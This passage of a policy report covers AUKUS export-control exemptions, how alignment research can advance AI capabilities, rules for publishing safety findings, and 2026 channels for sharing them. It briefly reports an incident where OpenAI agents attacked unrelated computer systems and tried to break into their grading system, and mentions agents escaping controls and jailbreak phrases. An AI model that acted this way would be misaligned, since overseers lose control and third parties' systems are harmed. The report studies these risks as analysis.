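If the drawings pass these checks, the company can send them without asking the State Department first. The value limit may not last, because Congress has since abolished the notification requirement for transfers under the exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The limit was still in the regulation in June 2026.

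The exemption can also cover classified drawings if both companies follow their countries' security rules. An engineer at the manufacturer who holds both Australian and another citizenship can see the classified drawings with a security clearance of "secret" or above from any of the three governments, even if the other citizenship is from a country to which the ITAR normally bans arms exports. For unclassified drawings, a separate exemption covers employees with other nationalities and does not require a clearance. These rules partly address the 2009 concern about Britain's foreign employees, because the United States now accepts British and Australian vetting of individuals.

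Records matter more when nobody has reviewed a transfer in advance. The State Department originally proposed a special record-keeping clause for AUKUS, but dropped it because companies using any ITAR exemption already have to keep records. The records help officials investigate a suspicious transfer afterwards, but by then the drawings may have gone somewhere else.

The Adelaide manufacturer needs American permission to send the drawings, or any sensor it makes from them, to a customer in Japan. The exemption removes a licence requirement between the three allies, but the United States still controls later exports.

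### The Excluded Technologies List

Each of the three governments keeps its own Excluded Technologies List, and the lists differ because they are based on different national export laws. The American list includes some items that the United States has agreed to control under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement between governments to limit the spread of missiles. It also covers certain classified electronic warfare equipment and much of the technical knowledge behind submarines.

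The State Department's interim rule of August 2024, published in the Federal Register as *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), removed some of the exclusions proposed in May and added others. It removed the exclusion for source code entirely, along with one for certain drone flight controls. A company that no longer needs a licence to share something can still refuse to share it, so the change did not entitle Britain to the F-35's code. The added exclusions included some classified technology for gathering electronic intelligence. For uncrewed underwater vehicles, the department excluded know-how on classified payloads (the equipment they carry) and on classified ways of making them harder to detect.

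The final rule followed on 30 December 2025. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) added the exemption for contractors supporting armed forces abroad and clarified that government departments could take part, but left the excluded list unchanged. One commenter had warned that the entry for submarines and undersea craft would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The department replied that it needed to keep reviewing such transfers to protect critical technologies, and promised to review the list every year for the first five years.

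Companies did not always use available exemptions. In February 2026 American and Australian officials exchanged letters to encourage their use. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment* tells companies to use an exemption where one applies "rather than defaulting to licence applications". A cautious exporter has some reason to prefer a licence, because it confirms that the government has approved the transfer, whereas a company relying on an exemption may break the law if it misreads the excluded list.

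On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list, according to the US Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. They also announced the first Pillar II "signature project", which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles. The countries plan to use them for surveillance, strikes and protecting seabed infrastructure, with deliveries starting in 2027. Britain will contribute £150 million.

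The project needs some of the technology that the list excludes. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a law firm briefing, warned that the most sensitive work on payloads might still require ordinary licences. The governments had not published any change to the list by 1 June, the date of the briefing. They may be able to avoid the problem by using section 126.4 of the ITAR, an older exemption for work under agreements between governments. Even so, it is awkward that the partnership's first major joint project overlaps with the exceptions to its own trade reform.

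### How much trade the reform freed

When the governments announced the reform in August 2024, Australia said the reform would remove the licence requirement from 70% of American exports to Australia covered by the ITAR and 80% of those covered by the separate dual-use rules. Defense One's *US, UK, Australia loosen mutual export controls* reports that it would also eliminate about 900 permits for Australian exports to the United States. Britain expected the changes to cover up to £500 million of its defence exports a year.

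Later evidence broadly supports the ITAR figure. The State Department compared three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia with the excluded list and found that the list ruled out about 18% of them. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days. By the end of 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorised Users.

These figures count licences or measure the value of trade, so they are weak evidence of whether the three countries can share their most advanced work. A request to export a routine spare part counts the same as one for a new underwater weapon. The 70% figure also covers only part of the defence trade between the United States and Australia. A State Department official told Congress in 2023 that the "vast majority" of that trade took place through sales between the two governments. The ITAR does not apply to those sales, and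 the department said in January 2026 that it was not changing how such sales worked for Britain or Australia.

Greenwalt and Corben's *AUKUS enablers*, published in August 2024 by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, found that the proposed list excluded technologies central to both pillars. It concluded that the free-trade zone would be "AUKUS by country, but not by technology". Companies working on advanced projects told Greenwalt and Corben that they expected few benefits from the reform, and the two feared that AUKUS would share older weapons instead of developing new ones. The State Department has since shortened the list, so their criticism is partly out of date, but the exclusions for underwater vehicles suggest that the basic problem remains.

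Both sides can therefore be right, because the reform seems to have removed a lot of paperwork from ordinary defence trade, but the exclusions most affect the kind of technology that Pillar II is supposed to develop. The United States has reasons for some of these exclusions, such as its commitments on missile technology. A licence requirement also does not always stop cooperation. Before the exemption took effect, the three countries had tested drones together and developed a common AI algorithm to process data from their surveillance equipment.

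### American control over allied technology

Esau doubts that American export controls were ever the main obstacle to AUKUS. He argues that defence companies used the partnership to revive old complaints about the ITAR and ignored real weaknesses in British and Australian controls. In his view, Congress turned the companies' campaign to its own advantage. Australia and Britain had wanted an exemption from American rules, but had to make their own rules more like the American ones to get it.

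Australia changed its export controls the most. Its previous laws did not control transfers of military technology within the country or between foreign countries, and they did not depend on the recipient's nationality. Legislation passed in 2024 brought its controls closer to the ITAR and adopted the American concept of a deemed export. An Australian company may therefore need permission to share its own technology with a foreign colleague in Australia, even if the company has never used an American component.

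Greenwalt and Corben want fewer restrictions than Esau does, but they describe the reform similarly. They say it relied on Australia and Britain copying American controls when the three countries could have designed a common standard. They also recommend a joint system for admitting Authorised Users, with a fair way for companies to challenge decisions.

The United States had reasons to demand stricter rules. Former Australian and British military pilots had trained pilots in China, and gaps in Australian law had made it difficult to prosecute them. American technology could also have reached a rival more easily through an ally with weaker controls. Australia and Britain accepted the conditions in return for easier access to a much larger defence industry. However, the State Department decided whether their laws were good enough, and neither ally had a similar power to judge American law.

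The exemption also gives the United States continuing leverage, because it can narrow or suspend the terms. In 1999 the State Department removed several types of equipment from Canada's long-standing ITAR exemption after finding that companies had sent American technology to Canada, and from there to other countries, without authorisation. It expanded the exemption again in 2001, after Canada had tightened its export controls.

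## Alignment findings that also advance AI capabilities

The AUKUS governments can list the submarine and missile technologies they want to protect, but a shared alignment project would struggle to do the same because researchers may not know how much a safety method adds to capabilities until other people have used it. These capability externalities can arise mainly when alignment research makes a model more useful, reveals how models work, or produces tools that speed up AI research in general.

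### How human feedback made models more useful

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which does not teach it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers started with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and smaller versions of it. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the models to imitate, then ranked different answers to the same request. The researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict these rankings, then trained the language models further to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

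When answering from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also a better product for users. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

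RLHF added little new knowledge. Scores on some standard tests fell, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of the original training. The method mainly made existing abilities easier to use, including for harmful purposes. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

A more useful product can speed up AI by attracting money for stronger models, but people close to the work disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did so. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research after the company's chatbot ChatGPT became very popular. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he guessed that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". He argued that simpler techniques worked nearly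 as well and that others would have developed RLHF anyway.

A commenter replied that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He thought its effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily try, when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. Christiano was judging his own work, and ChatGPT was only months old at the time. They disagreed mostly about what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe.

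### What interpretability reveals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a neural network compute. It could help developers notice that a model is deceiving them even when its answers look harmless. Engineers could also use it to learn how to build a better model.

Alignment findings have already advanced AI capabilities on a small scale. Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied "induction heads", parts of a language model that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) identified two papers on improving AI capabilities that cited this work as a core motivation, which the papers' authors confirmed. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had otherwise contributed very little to capabilities, and that most advances had come from broad insights and trial and error.

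In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives the field more credit. He says that close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". His view differs partly because he counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability. A project that reviewed only papers labelled as interpretability could therefore miss many of the findings he has in mind.

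Some leading researchers have since become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers increasingly need monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such a monitor probably helps a competitor less than a full account of how the model works.

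Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to predict what a model will learn from a piece of training data and then change what it learns. If this works, a developer could stop a model from learning to deceive its users, and could presumably also use the technique to teach the model a profitable skill more efficiently.

### Automating alignment research

In 2026 Anthropic built a research system from its Claude models and said the system "turns compute into alignment progress". Several AI agents work on the same problem, each in a separate computing environment. They propose ideas, run experiments, and share findings and code. Anthropic published the system's code.

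By August, Anthropic had tried automated researchers on ten alignment failures. The automated researchers searched the literature, proposed fixes and tested them by training a model. For each failure, they found a fix that improved safety scores without making the models less capable, and the best methods also worked on tests the automated researchers had not seen. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the model's behaviour and the safety target, while human researchers closed 20%. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

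The fixes themselves may give a competitor little help with capabilities, but the research system that found them could give more. An agent that can propose and test ways to reduce deception can probably also find ways to improve a model's coding or mathematics. In both cases it needs a reliable score for whether an idea worked. A shared project could publish a fix and keep the system private, although this would achieve less if rivals had equally good research agents. The evaluator METR concluded in November 2026 that AI help probably explained most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

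### Do safety benchmarks measure safety or capabilities?

A project might try to identify risky findings by checking whether safety scores rise along with capabilities. The best-known study of this relationship, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), uses its title to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as progress on safety.

The main analysis covered 26 language models trained to chat or follow instructions. The researchers converted each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings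 are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions, used to study how people can supervise AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
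| Resisting harmful requests that another AI keeps refining | TAP | −0.43 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

A higher score means a safer model in every row. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, also have a correlation of about 0.8. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capabilities. However, more capable models did worse on several important measures, so the study does not suggest that greater capability alone makes AI safe.

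A property's correlation with accuracy can depend heavily on how researchers score the property. For example, a model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a correlation with accuracy of 0.96 under the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, but only 0.20 under a measure of calibration alone. They concluded that verbal arguments about whether a research area is distinct from capabilities are unreliable and that researchers should measure the relationship.

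Later studies support the point about scoring, but they also show that such measurements can change greatly with the set of models tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether a recorded series of actions was unsafe. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with an R-Judge measure that counted both missed unsafe actions and false alarms, but only 0.16 with how often models recognised harmless actions. The second correlation was 0.85 in an earlier test of just nine models.

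They also thought at first that they had found a trade-off between recognising harmless actions and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared when they had results for 18. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in strength, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is a firmer basis than seven, but all of them are from 2024 or earlier.

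*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents turn to dangerous tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measures capability with the ranking from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues classed an earlier version of that ranking as an alignment benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also finds that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety-specific training made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have.

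These correlations compare finished models, and a high correlation usually means that better models get better safety scores. They don't measure whether publishing a safety method would help other people build better models, which is what the publication decision depends on. For example, a project could publish a list of common misconceptions to help models do well on TruthfulQA. The list would hardly help anyone build a more powerful system, despite the correlation of 0.81.

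A low correlation is no more reassuring, because a method's effect on one score does not show what else readers could do with the method. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their figures do not cover the induction heads research. Training the same model with and without a new method and comparing the resulting capabilities would be a better test. It would measure the method's direct effect within one laboratory, but not the ideas it might give people elsewhere.

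### The debate over publishing interpretability research

Hobbhahn and Chan begin with the case for openness. Alignment is probably a hard problem that needs many people, and newcomers cannot build on work they have not seen. Researchers who expect to publish take more care, and readers can find their mistakes. Publishing also attracts academics, who need publications for their careers. Developers in other companies and countries can adopt a safety method much more easily if they can read how it works.

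Critics of publishing such findings openly point out that most machine learning researchers do not work on alignment, so most readers of a widely shared paper will be more interested in capabilities. If dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, safety researchers have less time to prepare. A cautious developer may also lose some of its lead over rivals, leaving it less time to test a system before someone else releases one. Publishing tests for deception could make them less useful, because developers might train models to pass those particular tests.

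Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. Researchers would first show findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely. For work in between, they could post on a specialist forum, where a larger share of readers care about alignment, or release a preprint without promoting it at a conference. This is a form of tiered access that relies on trust and judgement rather than the contracts and expert committee that Microsoft and its partners used for their protein research.

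The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed most about whether safety and capabilities can be separated. One of them, Lucius, thought that proper alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand. He expected anyone with that much insight to be able to build much more powerful systems too. A commenter on their post who shared this view described alignment and capabilities as "all one tech tree" and doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would favour safety.

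Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed that the benefits would probably rise together. But he wanted a large and open field, because he considered interpretability crucial and thought researchers were still bad at it. He thought the choice of research mattered more than the rules for publishing it. Stephen Casper similarly suggested that researchers should often avoid work that is too dangerous to publish, much as American funders now refuse to pay for some virus experiments. He also noted that many interpretability techniques make models less capable, which strengthens the case for publishing those techniques.

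Nate Soares preferred a closed community whose members would share interpretability research freely with one another and promise not to use it to advance capabilities. A multinational project could offer something close to this. James Payor, another participant in the discussion, admired Anthropic's research on the internal circuits of language models but thought publishing it had probably done harm, because it had inspired attempts to design better architectures. Nanda was surprised that Payor saw so little benefit in drawing more researchers into the field.

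A writer known as 1a3orn, whom another participant quoted, argued that secrecy does more harm than people think. A small group working in private might succeed if interpretability depends on one great insight, but it will make much slower progress if interpretability depends on software that thousands of people use and gradually improve. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if developers everywhere could and did look inside their models. This argument is strongest for practical tools and weaker for a theoretical finding that a small group can check by itself.

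Outsiders may also be able to check a result without seeing the whole method. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, which would separate the evidence for a safety claim from details that could increase capabilities or reveal trade secrets. It compares this to the way drug companies publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. This would help a government decide whether to believe a developer's claims, but some of the benefit of publication would be lost because other developers couldn't use the method.

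There is also an economic argument that publishing capability findings could slow AI down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, if the companies keep their findings private, they get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If each immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, no company can get ahead, so none has a reason to rush. They then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

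These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the result holds only if every company publishes everything immediately. A single alignment paper with some value for capabilities would not end the competition. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which are a concern for a multinational project because they could read the published findings while keeping their own private.

### A rule for deciding whether to publish

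The disagreement becomes easier to follow with a simple, illustrative rule. A project should consider publishing a finding if

a × b > m × h

On the left, *a* is the share of developers who would adopt the finding, and *b* is how far the risk of catastrophe would fall if all developers did. On the right, *m* is the number of months by which publication would bring dangerous capabilities forward, and *h* is the risk that each of those months adds. *b* and *h* are in percentage points.

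Suppose that half of developers would adopt a finding, and that universal adoption would cut the risk by 0.4 points. Publication would then reduce the risk by 0.2 points. If publication also brings dangerous capabilities forward, and each month adds 0.1 points of risk, the increase cancels the reduction at two months. Publication is worthwhile if it brings those capabilities forward by less than that, and the project should not publish if it brings them forward by more.

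The project could also share the finding only with its members. Suppose the members include most of the developers likely to use it, so adoption falls only slightly, to 40%, while the acceleration falls to half a month.

| Option | a | b | m | h | Benefit (a × b) | Cost (m × h) | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, small acceleration | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
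| Publish, larger acceleration | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Share with members only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Sharing the finding only with members scores slightly higher than open publication, even though publication passed the test. Publishing to the whole world instead would add 0.04 points of benefit but 0.05 points of harm. A project should therefore compare all its options, instead of publishing whenever publication is better than silence. The margin is just 0.01 points, though. If only 37% of developers would adopt the finding through the project, open publication would be better.

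The rule also helps to explain the debate over interpretability. If Lucius is right that safety and capability benefits grow in proportion, a deeper finding raises both the safety benefit *b* and the months of acceleration *m*. The rule then gives the same answer, but a mistake does more harm. For 1a3orn's bargain, *m* is six and *a* is close to one, since nearly everyone would use the tools. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points to the risk of catastrophe, the tools would have to cut that risk by more than 0.6 points to justify the acceleration.

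Nobody can yet measure most of these inputs. Adoption is the easiest because developers sometimes describe their safety methods, but companies may keep them private, and a project has to estimate adoption before it publishes. Researchers can test whether a method reduces deception in an experiment, but they cannot convert that result into a change in the risk of catastrophe. *m* is almost as hard to estimate. Even years after the first RLHF research, Christiano described its effect in days, while his critic described it in billions of dollars.

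The risk per month is just as uncertain. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would lower the danger by giving safety research more time. In the scenario where companies race, Gan's figures imply that a month's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, or 20 times the value of *h* used above. Publication in the first example would then be worthwhile only if it brought dangerous capabilities forward by less than about three days. At the slower, coordinated pace, a month's delay cuts the chance by only about 0.2 points. Delay can even increase the risk if safety research is making no progress, because it prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

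Some of the inputs also depend on one another. Outside criticism might improve a method, so *b* could be higher for a published finding than for one that only members have seen. A leak from a member could raise *m* almost to its value under open publication, without producing the same adoption. And the rule assumes that if half of developers adopt a finding, the world gets half the benefit. The world would get much less if the other half included the most reckless developers.

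## How AI safety findings are shared between companies and countries in 2026

No project yet brings together the main AI companies and their governments, so they cannot share a finding only among the members of one. Instead, governments test some models together, companies warn one another about threats, and a few outside evaluators read documents that the public cannot see. These arrangements mostly cover risks, tests and incidents. They seem to cover much less about how to train a safer model, which is the kind of finding most likely to advance capabilities as well.

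### Between governments

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes. The founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Anyone could download that model, so the institutes could compare their work without asking a company to reveal anything. Later exercises tested AI agents in several languages.

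In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. They could do this only because the companies gave them access.

Britain's institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in July 2025 with Canada's institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026. Many of the researchers the fund supports work at universities and need to publish for their careers. Letting them publish freely also protects American grantees' fundamental research exemption. Corporate sponsors and their rivals can both use the published findings to build stronger models.

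Scientists from China and the United States have agreed on some research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) lists safety problems on which competitors could cooperate, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aircraft safety. The 2026 edition makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Companies could apply this exception to almost any effective training method, which would exclude many of the findings that matter most for alignment. ITER's members also protected trade secrets, but mainly those they had developed outside the project.

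After a summit between the US and Chinese presidents in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Days earlier, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) had described the channel as only a possibility. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details.

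Governments can use an incident channel without disclosing much. China could warn the United States that an AI agent had escaped its controls without explaining how it had trained the agent. The Kennedy administration was similarly selective in what it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links. However, the warning would also reveal something about what the agent can do, so a government might delay it or leave out the most useful part.

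In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards.

### Between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. For example, if one company finds a phrase that defeats its model's safeguards, it can warn the other members before criminals try the phrase on those members' models. The three categories do not obviously cover a better way to train a model not to deceive people.

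On 15 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed closer cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been working with them on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal. Lehane compared this to cooperation in the airline industry. He described the work only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the companies were exchanging research or mainly discussing policy.

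The same three companies are also planning a standards body. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His proposal would start with voluntary reviews of models before release. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies are going ahead without government oversight and hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Doing so lets them start sooner, but it will be harder to convince outsiders that the standards are not written to suit the companies.

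In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed a broader system with three steps.

1. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.
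2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators would see far more than rival companies or foreign governments would. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development. It also described Anthropic's longstanding hope that other companies would adopt the safety methods it published. Amodei wanted the United States to work with China on safety but keep its export controls.

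Amodei's first essay describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which shows why companies might want to share their failures. A group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, investigated and published an account. Amodei urged every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. Other companies can use such an account to look for the same behaviour in their own agents without needing OpenAI's training methods.

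### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. If OpenAI warned Google about an attack that worked on both companies' models, customers would gain and competition would hardly suffer. An agreement to delay their next models would be much riskier legally, because customers would have to wait for a better product.

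Companies may avoid even useful exchanges if they are unsure what antitrust law allows. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has described AI companies' fear that cooperation would bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Another Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law permits.

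OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. They may not disagree much, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general and Amodei about measures that would slow development.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill with a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber threats, biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. In mid-September, Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as slim.

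A new method for detecting deception might count as information about loss of control, so the exemption could help an alignment project. But the exemption would only let companies share information, and they would need another legal basis to agree on a slower pace. An American law also could not protect them from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

### Export controls in the United States and China

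American export controls on AI mainly cover advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would also have required licences to export the weights, or parameters, of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before most of it was due to apply. A general method for making models more honest does not obviously need a licence, but work for a military customer could fall under stricter arms-export rules.

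China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely.

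The controls were still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing finds a method for detecting deception, and the method relies on one of the listed technologies. Colleagues in London can use it freely once the paper is public, but the laboratory may need a licence to send it to them privately for checking before publication. An exemption for technology that is "already public" also leaves some doubt about whether the first release needs a licence, as EU law did for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper.

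American law likewise favours publication over restricted sharing, and a company acting alone faces little antitrust risk when it publishes a safety method. Members-only sharing did slightly better than the other options in the previous section's illustrative calculation, but it is the most likely to need legal permission. A project might therefore publish a finding it would have preferred to restrict, or tell nobody about it.

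### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This is a dual-use subject. Governments and the public need to know whether AI is helping to build its successors faster than people can make them safe, but details of how Anthropic sped up its research could help other companies do the same.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees working inside the company, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

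METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements, the amount of computing power used in different areas, and forecasts for a future model. It also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and staff to learn what those models could do.

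The private risk report was less certain than the public one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

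#### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say whether they depended on something Anthropic had removed. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

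Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said the details were commercially sensitive but acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

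The explanation is plausible, since a competitor could use a list of the research tasks AI had accelerated most to decide where to invest. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have withheld less if it had no business to protect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material included an analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. Governments would particularly want that analysis because it bears on how much time they have to prepare.

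#### What an outside reader can check

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The table converts METR's estimates into months of progress at the earlier pace.

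| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Earlier-pace progress in 12 months | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24 months (16–36) | The reasoning METR published, but not the redacted evidence |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | 23 months (18–34) | The method and the trend, but not the tests of unreleased models |
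| Same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 times | 13–35 months | How much the answer depends on METR's choices |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months | Scores for the released models |

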